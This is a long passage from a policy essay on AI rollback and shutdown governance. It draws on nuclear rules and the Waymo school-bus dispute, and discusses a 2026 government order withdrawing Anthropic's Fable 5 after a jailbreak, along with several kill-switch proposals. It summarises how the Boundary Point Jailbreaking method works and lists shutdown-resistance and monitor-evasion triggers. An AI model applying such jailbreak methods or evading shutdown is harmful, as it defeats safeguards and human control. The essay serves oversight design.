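Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Its trading loss was about 38 times as large, and even the risk of losing that much had not made the firm prepare. A company can underestimate the risk to itself as well as to others, so penalties alone are unlikely to produce a working chain of command. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its incident response.

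### Emergency decisions in a nuclear plant

Operators of nuclear plants have the opposite difficulty. They have detailed rules for almost everything, and in an emergency the rules may require the wrong action. Two short paragraphs of US regulations, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), deal with this. (CFR is the Code of Federal Regulations.) Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications if three conditions hold:

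1. There is an emergency.
2. The public's health and safety immediately require the action.
3. No action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

A licensed senior operator, at the minimum, must approve the action before anyone takes it.

This exception exists only for safety, so a plant can't use it merely to keep selling electricity. Because people can know only so much in an emergency, the third condition requires operators to prove only that no solution within the rules was immediately apparent, not that none existed.

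The same regulations contain a separate exception for national security emergencies, in which a different decision-maker, the national command authority, designates the objectives through the NRC.

Industry staff disagreed about whether the phrase "at the minimum" meant that a licensed senior operator still had to approve the decision when someone more senior was present. An industry template that the NRC approved in 2004 required even the highest-ranking official at a plant to get that approval. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition* (2008), a draft issued for comment, explained that the rule didn't require this. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they don't need an operator's licence or the approval of someone who has one. A plant may still choose to require both signatures.

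The NRC's reading requires only one signature, but it can move the decision from someone who knows the reactor to someone who knows the budget. The template combines rank with expertise but may take longer. For an AI rollback, the better minimum level of authority is the engineer on duty, who would not have to refer the decision to a superior. An available senior manager could add a restriction but couldn't forbid the rollback.

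The NRC has kept this arrangement in a newer part of the nuclear regulations. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* contains nearly the same emergency exception and again names the operators who may approve a departure, without needing the regulator's agreement first. Outside such emergencies, the regulator decides. Under older NRC staff guidance, a plant can ask the agency not to enforce a licence condition for a specified time, and the agency may agree while recognising that the plant will be violating its licence.

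A rollback commitment needs a similar clause because rolling back may be the wrong action, as it was at Knight. Suppose a jailbreak meets the trigger for a rollback, but a quick test shows that the earlier version gives out the same dangerous instructions even more readily. The engineer on duty should then be able to withdraw the model instead. The clause would state when staff may depart from the commitment, allow only measures that protect people at least as well as a rollback, and name the role that approves them. Without it, an engineer might carry out a harmful rollback because the commitment required it, or a manager might do nothing and justify it by saying the earlier version is dangerous.

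### Waymo and the Austin school buses

In all these arrangements, the person who decides works for the company that runs the system, and the people in danger may have no say. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, tried to get the driverless-taxi company Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed a school bus 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. Five of these violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one case, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student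 crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made more thorough updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Four days later, the head of the defects office at the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped during those hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The email contained no order to stop.

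Waymo kept operating after Austin ISD asked it to stop. It received its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December, and the district repeated its request on 4 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). A district spokesperson said that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations". Waymo gave no reasons when Reuters asked for them, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025). It said it had quickly updated its software and would continue to improve it.

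Waymo then announced a voluntary recall, which consisted of a software update. According to The Washington Times (2025), Waymo had already installed the update between 5 and 17 November, so the citation of 1 December came after the fix. By 23 January 2026 the district had documented 23 incidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had opened its own inquiry. Education Week (2026) quotes the district asking again for a halt during school hours.

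Waymo had an argument for continuing. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement carried by FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If so, a halt could increase the danger to pedestrians by putting passengers into cars with human drivers. The district was also asking Waymo to give up more than eight hours of business each school day until it could offer a guarantee that no driver, human or automated, can honestly give.

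But Peña's figure is the company's own, and an average over all streets is weak evidence of how its cars behave near a stopped school bus. Five violations in about two weeks after a claimed repair are good evidence that the repair hadn't worked. Waymo could have offered a narrower halt, such as keeping its cars off streets where buses were picking up children. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses for tests with two Waymo cars in early December. A halt only until those tests ended would have been much easier to accept than one with no practical end.

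Whoever was right about the risk, Waymo alone decided whether to stop its cars. The district could issue citations, send letters and threaten legal action, but it couldn't stop the cars even for one morning. *The Voluntary Brake*, The AI Monitor's commentary on AI companies' safety policies, argues that a decision to stop becomes negotiable if it rests only with the firm that benefits from continuing. It also acknowledges that outside overseers may not yet have the technical competence to hold full authority to stop an AI system.

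Outsiders such as school districts and hospitals could have a more limited power to file a documented complaint that the company must answer in writing within a day. If the company refused to act, an independent engineer named in advance would decide whether to roll back the system, and a narrow restriction would apply in the meantime. The engineer would need access to the company's data, and the company would need protection from complaints by competitors or cranks. Limiting the right to complain to named public bodies and large customers would prevent most such complaints, though it would exclude ordinary users. Regulators with the power to compel a halt may still have to step in if the company ignores the engineer.

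### One person to stop, several to restart

Another way to counter commercial pressure is to make a system easier to stop than to restart. Under *asymmetric authority*, any one of several people can stop the system, but several must agree to restart it.

O'Brien and colleagues give two examples of stopping powers that several parties share. Toyota's production lines had an "Andon cord", which any worker could pull to pause production. Amazon adapted the idea so that customer service agents can remove a product from sale after reports of defects. During the trials of COVID-19 vaccines, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials after a participant fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could order a pause. Restarting took longer because the board investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators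 in five countries to continue one of its trials.

Nuclear law has the same asymmetry. Under another section of the eCFR, an operator must shut down a reactor that exceeds a safety limit and may not restart it until the NRC gives permission. After certain earthquakes, the operator must also shut down the plant and then show the NRC that it has no damage that would make operation unsafe.

The argument for asymmetry is that a missed fault may kill people, while a needless stop interrupts service for some hours. Staff also tend to have uneven information. The one engineer who has seen the worrying transcript may be unable to persuade four colleagues who haven't, especially at the end of a long shift.

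Suppose five people watch a model. Each recognises a genuine fault 60% of the time and mistakes a harmless signal for a fault 2% of the time. They judge independently and see 100 warnings a year, of which five are genuine. (These figures are invented.) If any one of *n* people can stop the model, and each recognises a fault with probability *d*, the probability of a stop is

> 1 − (1 − d)^n

For five people, that is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. The same formula gives a 9.6% chance that a harmless warning will cause a stop.

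| Who can stop the model | Genuine faults stopped, out of 5 a year | Needless stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Any one of the five | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Any three of the five, acting together | 3.4 | Fewer than 0.01 |

Compared with a vote of three, letting anyone stop the model catches about 1.5 more genuine faults a year but adds nine needless stops. About one in seven of the extra stops is justified, so by the break-even rule a genuine fault must do about seven times as much harm as a stop. Helping someone create a pathogen would clearly meet that threshold, but excessive flattery might not.

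In practice, five people looking at the same dashboard will often make the same mistake, so the numbers for the different arrangements would be closer together. Adding a sixth engineer to the shift would help less than adding someone who sees different evidence, such as a support worker who reads complaints.

Requiring several signatures is more useful for restarting a system than for rolling it back. If each reviewer independently approves 20% of faulty versions, three who must all agree will approve fewer than 1%. Requiring all three would also delay the return of sound versions. If each reviewer approves a sound version 90% of the time, all three will agree only 73% of the time; otherwise users will wait for another review.

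The main objection to asymmetric authority is that it invites needless stops, and each one lasts longer because several people must agree to end it. Customers who needlessly lose a service nine times a year will look for another supplier, and managers will be tempted to take the power to stop it away from staff. Someone who stole an engineer's password could also use it to interrupt the service.

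A developer can address much of this by making a mistaken stop short and mild. One person could apply a restriction or return users to an earlier version that the company has already tested. If testers can't reproduce the fault, two people outside the product division could lift the stop within a few hours. Only a confirmed fault would require the full review. If this cuts a needless stop from 24 hours to four and its cost falls in proportion, the harm from a genuine fault in the example would need to be only about twice the cost of a full stop, instead of seven times. Someone with a stolen password could return users to a slightly older model, which would be a nuisance but would gain the thief little.

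This reply is weaker when no safe earlier version exists. Stopping the model then means withdrawing it, and one person's mistake could leave a hospital without the service. A developer might reasonably require a second signature for withdrawal, except when lives appear to be in immediate danger.

The formal right to stop a system is also of little use to engineers who expect to be punished for an expensive false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Andon cord and the vaccine trials, but neither example shows how often people stay silent when a stop would be costly. Knight doesn't show this either, because its staff had no clear rule to follow. In drills, a developer could let some shifts stop the model alone and require others to get approval, then compare how quickly they act and how often they stop it needlessly. At least some of the drills should be unannounced, because staff who know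 they are in a drill may be more willing than usual to stop the model.

A commitment that combines these arrangements could read:

The engineer on duty does not need approval to apply any tested restriction or return users to the last tested version. Withdrawing the model requires a second engineer, unless lives appear to be in immediate danger. No manager may cancel a stop alone. If testers cannot reproduce the fault, two people outside the product division may lift the stop. If testers confirm the fault, the version may return only after three named reviewers agree. The company will not penalise anyone for a stop made in good faith.

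The sentence about managers is the most likely to meet resistance, but without it a vice-president could put the faulty version back into service with one phone call.

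## Government orders to withdraw a model

Austin's school district could ask Waymo to stop its cars but had no power to compel it. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government used export controls to bar some users from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic ended up withdrawing it from everyone. Legislators, experts and AI companies have since proposed ways to write a power to compel withdrawal into law.

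### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it classifiers that block requests related to cyberattacks. As a safety margin, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

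Researchers at Amazon soon bypassed the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities in response to their prompts, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology, and can apply even inside the United States. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and describes it as the first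 known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government ordered a restriction based on nationality, not a general shutdown. The restriction took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it suspended both models for all users. The government would have done better to choose a measure that Anthropic could carry out as written. The order also barred foreign employees from using Fable 5, which may have excluded some of the engineers best placed to repair it.

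Anthropic's other models stayed in service, and Opus 4.8 was the obvious fallback. Users could select it by hand, but customers had to change any programs that requested Fable 5 by name. The National Law Review advised companies to search their internal tools and sales platforms for such requests. It singled out software that automatically adopts the newest model, which could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost access to it three days later.

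Exactly how long the shutdown took is not publicly known. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated 12 June, Anthropic said it was removing access but gave no completion time. Montti (2026), in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*, reported the suspension at 04:12 UTC on 13 June (12:12 a.m. in Washington). The news was therefore public within 6 hours and 51 minutes of the directive, though some requests may still have been getting through at that point.

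Reposted announcements make this interval easy to misjudge. Someone who read Montti's 04:12 as Eastern time would calculate nearly 11 hours, and someone who compared only the dates might conclude that Anthropic waited a day. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) avoids the problem by giving the directive's arrival in both Eastern time and GMT.

| Event | Eastern time | Time since the directive |
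|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the directive | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | – |
| Montti reports the suspension | 13 June, 12:12 a.m. | 6 hours 51 minutes |
| Government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 26 June | 14 days |
| Government lifts the controls on Fable 5 | 30 June | 18 days |
| Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own platforms | 1 July | 19 days |

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, also reports that access began to return on 1 July. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to reconnect those platforms as quickly as possible.

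Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. If those tests were right, the new classifier settled the dispute but did little to limit what attackers could do.

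### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The government said little in public about its reasons. According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic failed to fix it immediately and disable access. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern and officials had offered only "verbal evidence".

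Still, there was a reasonable case for a quick stop. Fable 5 had Mythos 5's abilities behind a layer of safeguards, so anyone who fully bypassed them would have an exceptionally strong tool for cyberattacks. Officials may not have known on that Friday how much Amazon's technique could unlock. CNAS also notes, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute had needed only hours to build a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to longer agent tasks. Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with CNAS's account if the institute's technique worked only for some kinds of request.

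Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique was narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that weaker models could do the same. By the end of June it had tested eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, on the one exploit that had been demonstrated, and all eight could produce it.

Anthropic's best argument is that attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm, and by the break-even rule even a small disruption was not justified. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large financial interest in the result. But the government later accepted a repair aimed at this one technique, which suggests that officials had also come to see the problem as narrow.

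Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything. Recent research supports this. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the UK institute developed in February 2026 that needs no access to a model's weights. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses, distorts them at random until some get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion while adjusting the attack text to keep the score high, until undistorted prompts get through too.

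However, the government may have had a narrower standard in mind, such as any jailbreak of a model with Mythos 5's cyber abilities. That would have affected few other models. Anthropic couldn't know which standard it had failed because the government hadn't published one.

The government thus had a decision-maker, an action and a deadline, but no published trigger. Anthropic's statement described strong safeguards and thorough monitoring, but gave no time limit for assessing a reported jailbreak and acting on the result. Officials expected an immediate fix, and Anthropic saw nothing that needed one urgently. If Anthropic had promised to reproduce any credible report within 12 hours and test the jailbreak on weaker models, the two sides could at least have argued over test results.

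A stop of a day or two while government testers tried the technique on other models would have been easy to defend, but eighteen days of controls are much harder to justify on the evidence either side has published.

### A standing process for jailbreak reports

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Under the proposal, the government's testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, test each one on several companies' models and grade it through a permanent process, so that officials don't have to improvise. They would also share their findings across government, decide when a jailbreak can be made public, and meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

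CNAS would judge severity on four criteria. On the facts Anthropic has given, Amazon's technique would look fairly mild:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether it works for one prompt, one field or several | Narrow |
| Depth | Whether it works for one exchange, a conversation or a long agent task | Unclear |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting content is | Low, since weaker models could produce it |
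| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or repeat it | Limited; researchers had shared it with the government |

The government's response would depend on the severity of the problem, and it need not involve the model. If a jailbreak enabled many more people to attack hospitals' computers, for example, the government could help hospitals secure those computers. This would be especially useful if the model's weights were already public, because nobody could then withdraw it.

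The comparison with other models is probably the most valuable step in the proposal, because it addresses the main factual dispute in the Fable 5 case and doesn't depend on the developer's word. But CNAS gives developers no appeal and sets no deadlines for these steps, so under the proposal Anthropic could have spent the same 18 days waiting for an official severity grade.

CAISI may also be too weak for the job. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope the connection will bring it more prominence and money, while critics fear the White House could alter or suppress its findings.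 A severity grade that companies suspected of being political would resolve few disputes.

### California's proposals

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked several companies.

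California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models and ongoing checks by an independent organisation that the switch works. The order itself imposes no duties on developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI sent proposals to California Governor Gavin Newsom, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. On 15 October, Anthropic proposed that the state's attorney general be able to ask a court to suspend a model if an independent evaluation confirms a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover the model's deployment, further development and internal use by the company. Anthropic also wants developers to build "circuit breakers" that can isolate a single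 agent, a customer, one deployment or the whole model.

OpenAI proposed on 20 October that developers be required to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arises. It dislikes the term "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the danger, a company might have to stop training a model, isolate an agent, take away its tools or network access, or suspend a service. OpenAI would divide these duties among developers, computing providers and the businesses that deploy models, according to what each controls.

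OpenAI's plan would ensure that a willing company can act quickly, but it would have done little to resolve the Fable 5 dispute, because Anthropic could already switch the model off and disagreed that it needed to. Anthropic's plan addresses a company that refuses by requiring the government to bring independent evidence to a judge. That requirement would also have greatly helped Anthropic in June, when the government had offered it only verbal evidence.

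Newsom presented the state's recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the four outside experts who advised on them were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They are two academics who study AI governance, a former head of the White House science office and a former technology executive.

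The recommendations go further than either company's plan. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, reports that state officials could order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before court review, but the developer could challenge it and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. If an earlier version were safe, they would presumably have to order a rollback instead of a shutdown. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order.

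Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as intended for cases where companies refuse to contain a dangerous system. A developer that kept a precise rollback commitment would then rarely face an order, because it would already have rolled the system back.

Any such order would depend on evidence from auditors, whom developers usually choose and pay themselves. Rif Saurous of the auditing non-profit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Anthropic's proposal would pay evaluators from a common state-managed fund. Either change would make an auditor's finding more credible to a judge, but it would also give the state influence over the auditors whose evidence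 it needs.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

### Proposals in Washington and the law in Brussels

In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917, in committee.

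The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or roll them back to an earlier version of the model, but could decide not to require rollback.

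The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
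- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Incidents during structured testing don't count. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have qualified, since researchers found it and nobody reported any harm from it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, which is broader than the bill's text. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to wait until an incident had happened. An agent resisting a shutdown counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the wait might be short in that case. If criminals were about to use a jailbreak against a power grid, the Secretary would probably have no authority to act until the attack had caused harm.

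A company under an order would have to comply "as soon as practicable", a phrase with the same weakness as "promptly". It would also have to preserve the model's weights, tell users and confirm its compliance to the Secretary, who would then verify it by audit, inspection or data from the system. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would count as denied. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken one could last until the Secretary or the court ended it.

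Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer could use this procedure to make a voluntary rollback commitment enforceable.

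In October, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned that lawmakers wanted kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. The main proposals differ considerably on the question of who decides, and so does the existing European law:

| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
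| Anthropic's proposal | A court, at the attorney general's request | An independent evaluation that confirms a risk of catastrophic harm | The company can contest the request in court |
| OpenAI's proposal | The company that controls the system | A threat that calls for a shutdown | None needed when the company acts on its own |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Court review while the order is in force |
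| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A finding that the measure is necessary and appropriate | The EU's courts |

### Acting before or after a hearing

Officials will sometimes order a withdrawal by mistake, and that affects far more people than most regulatory mistakes do. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Requiring a court's approval first would prevent some mistaken shutdowns but would also leave a dangerous model running while the judge considers the evidence.

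Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would do each day and *C* the daily cost of a shutdown. If courts and reviewers reach the right answer in the end, an immediate order is better when

> p × H × (days to get a court's decision) > (1 − p) × C × (days to lift a mistaken order)

Suppose that a real danger would do $500 million of damage a day, a shutdown costs $20 million a day and a court needs two days to decide. (These figures are invented.) The time that officials take to correct a mistake then makes a large difference:

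| Time to lift a mistaken order | An immediate order is better if the danger is at least this likely |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 4% |
| 7 days | 12% |
| 19 days | 28% |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would wait at most seven days for the Secretary's answer, whereas Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Officials can reasonably act on weak evidence if the review is fast, but if it is slow, they should get much better evidence or go to court before they act.

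When many lives are at risk, *H* is so large that even a very low probability justifies an immediate order. California's approach therefore seems the best of these for catastrophic risks, provided that courts actually review orders within days. An order could also lapse after, say, 72 hours unless officials show a judge that they have reproduced the danger, which would give the government a reason to test quickly.

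A mistaken shutdown can endanger people if a hospital or a power company depends on the model. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. Requiring the same consideration before each order would be safer. Officials could also exempt verified hospitals from orders that concern only misuse, as a rollback commitment can.

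### Systems that no one company can switch off

A shutdown order works best against a closed model. As OpenAI told California, a developer can't always switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model. An agent may also use one company's model, run on another company's servers and hold passwords to a third company's accounts. Cutting off the model, the servers or the accounts alone may not undo what the agent has already started.

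This objection is a good reason not to rely on one button, but governments can still use shutdown powers because many of the most capable models are closed and orders can go to several companies. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a system and offer it to others, as well as those that developed it, so it would reach some businesses that only host a model. But its $500 million revenue threshold would exclude smaller hosts, and nobody could enforce an order against someone who runs a downloaded copy at home. A government can therefore reliably stop an open-weight model only before the developer publishes the weights.

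Governments and developers could also practise withdrawals on harmless systems. The California experts would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down in an emergency. A useful demonstration would include cloud platforms and at least one large customer, because a company can easily switch off its own website and overlook a copy running elsewhere.

### Political misuse

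Officials could use a shutdown power against a company they dislike. The Fable 5 order raised this suspicion because the Trump administration was already feuding with Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in April the White House abruptly asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading CAISI, and that some officials blamed the feud. This doesn't show that the June order was a punishment. Amazon's researchers had found a real jailbreak, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. But outsiders can't easily rule out a political motive when the government has published no technical evidence for its decision.

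Five days after the order, Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) criticised similar secrecy in the administration's wider policy. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced cyber abilities and gave the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Hickok accepts that publishing the tests could show adversaries which exploits the government can't detect. But the executive order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and she argues that it leaves the administration room to intervene against companies.

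The need for secrecy is much weaker once a developer has repaired the fault. Officials could show a judge the evidence in private, then publish it after the repair, leaving out any details that would still help attackers. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on each order, including the finding behind it, but would exempt companies' confidential submissions from public-records laws. Giving the power to a state wouldn't remove the political risk, since Newsom is widely expected to run for president.

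Officials could also abuse the power by sparing a company they favour. Courts are a poor safeguard because there is no order to challenge. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted by iXBT, argues that independent overseers should examine a developer's failure to act as well as the measures it takes. They should examine a government's failure to act too. If an independent evaluator recommends a shutdown and officials decline, the law could require them to give the legislature their reasons in writing within a few days.

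## Testing the procedure and restoring service

A rollback fails if the earlier version no longer starts or if some users stay on the faulty one, whether a duty engineer or a government ordered the rollback. A developer can find such problems beforehand by rehearsing. It also needs a way to decide, after the emergency, whether the withdrawn version may return.

### What a rehearsal can prove

The least disruptive rehearsal sends a small share of live traffic to the previous version for an hour and then moves it back. It can show that the routing works, that the old weights work with the current filters and that customers' programs can read the old version's output. Moving 1% of requests for an hour disturbs users about as much in total as moving everyone for 36 seconds. But it barely tests capacity. If the full service needs 10,000 chips, the rehearsal uses about 100, and engineers still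 don't know whether they can free the rest. A random 1% will also include few requests from small customers, so the developer should ask hospitals and others with unusual software to take part.

A timed full exercise moves every user off the current version, preferably at a quiet hour. The organisers can plant a report of an invented fault where real reports arrive and time the response from that moment, so that the exercise measures detection and decision as well as execution. It ends when the traffic records of every platform show no requests reaching that version. O'Brien and colleagues want staff to train for unfamiliar events as well as likely or severe ones, so some exercises should use a fault that matches none of the listed triggers.

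One successful exercise proves only that the company can meet its deadline under those conditions, perhaps with luck. If each rollback has a probability *q* of finishing on time, independently of the others, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *q*^*n*. Five in a row would happen 5% of the time even if *q* were only 55%. Few companies will move all their users often enough to get much stronger evidence from counting successes, so they should publish how long each exercise took. Five exercises that lasted between 14 and 17 hours are much better evidence for a 24-hour deadline than a statement that all five met it.

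Between exercises, the earlier version can become unusable even if nobody changes it, because the software around it changes. An automatic weekly check could load it, send it a fixed set of requests and compare its answers with last week's. This would show that the version still runs, but to show that it is still safe, testers also have to add tests for the serious jailbreaks and faults discovered since it left service. Nuclear plants treat equipment as failed if operators miss its test. A developer could likewise stop counting a version as its fallback once the last check is more than two weeks old.

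Outsiders can't watch a company's rollback exercises, so they need a record that an auditor can inspect. It should give the time of each step, the role that ordered it, the share of traffic on each version and anything that went wrong. With access to the raw traffic logs, an auditor can confirm that an exercise happened as the company describes, though not that the next one will succeed. A company could still record only the exercises that went well, but registering the dates with the auditor in advance would prevent that.

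No AI developer appears to have published the results of a rollback rehearsal, though some may hold them privately. The shutdown demonstrations that California's experts propose would fill part of this gap.

The closest official guidance is nonbinding and concerns product recalls. FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) suggests that firms expecting complicated recalls consider mock recalls, measure the results, and change the plan or retrain staff if the results are poor. It also advises firms to give named staff the authority to carry out a recall, and to consider naming alternates. Some food companies must write a recall plan under the rule in eCFR's *Recall plan*, but they can't know whether the plan works until they try it. A food company can't easily clear real shops for practice, but an AI developer can move real users to an old version and back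 in an afternoon, so it has less excuse for not testing the rollback itself.

### Why restoration needs a stricter test than withdrawal

Suppose a developer withdraws a model whenever it produces ten or more severe outputs in an hour, and restores it once engineers have reduced the average to nine an hour. Hourly counts vary by chance. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the restored model will produce ten or more severe outputs in 41% of hours, and the developer will have to withdraw it again after about two and a half hours on average.

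| Average severe outputs an hour after restoration | Chance of ten or more in a given hour | Average time until the next withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41% | 2.4 hours |
| 6 | 8% | 12 hours |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5 days |
| 3 | 0.1% | 38 days |
| 2 | 0.005% | 2.5 years |

A thermostat has the same problem. If it switched the heating at exactly 20°C, the boiler would turn on and off constantly, so it might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. The developer in the example could likewise keep ten as the limit for withdrawal and restore the model only once its average is below three.

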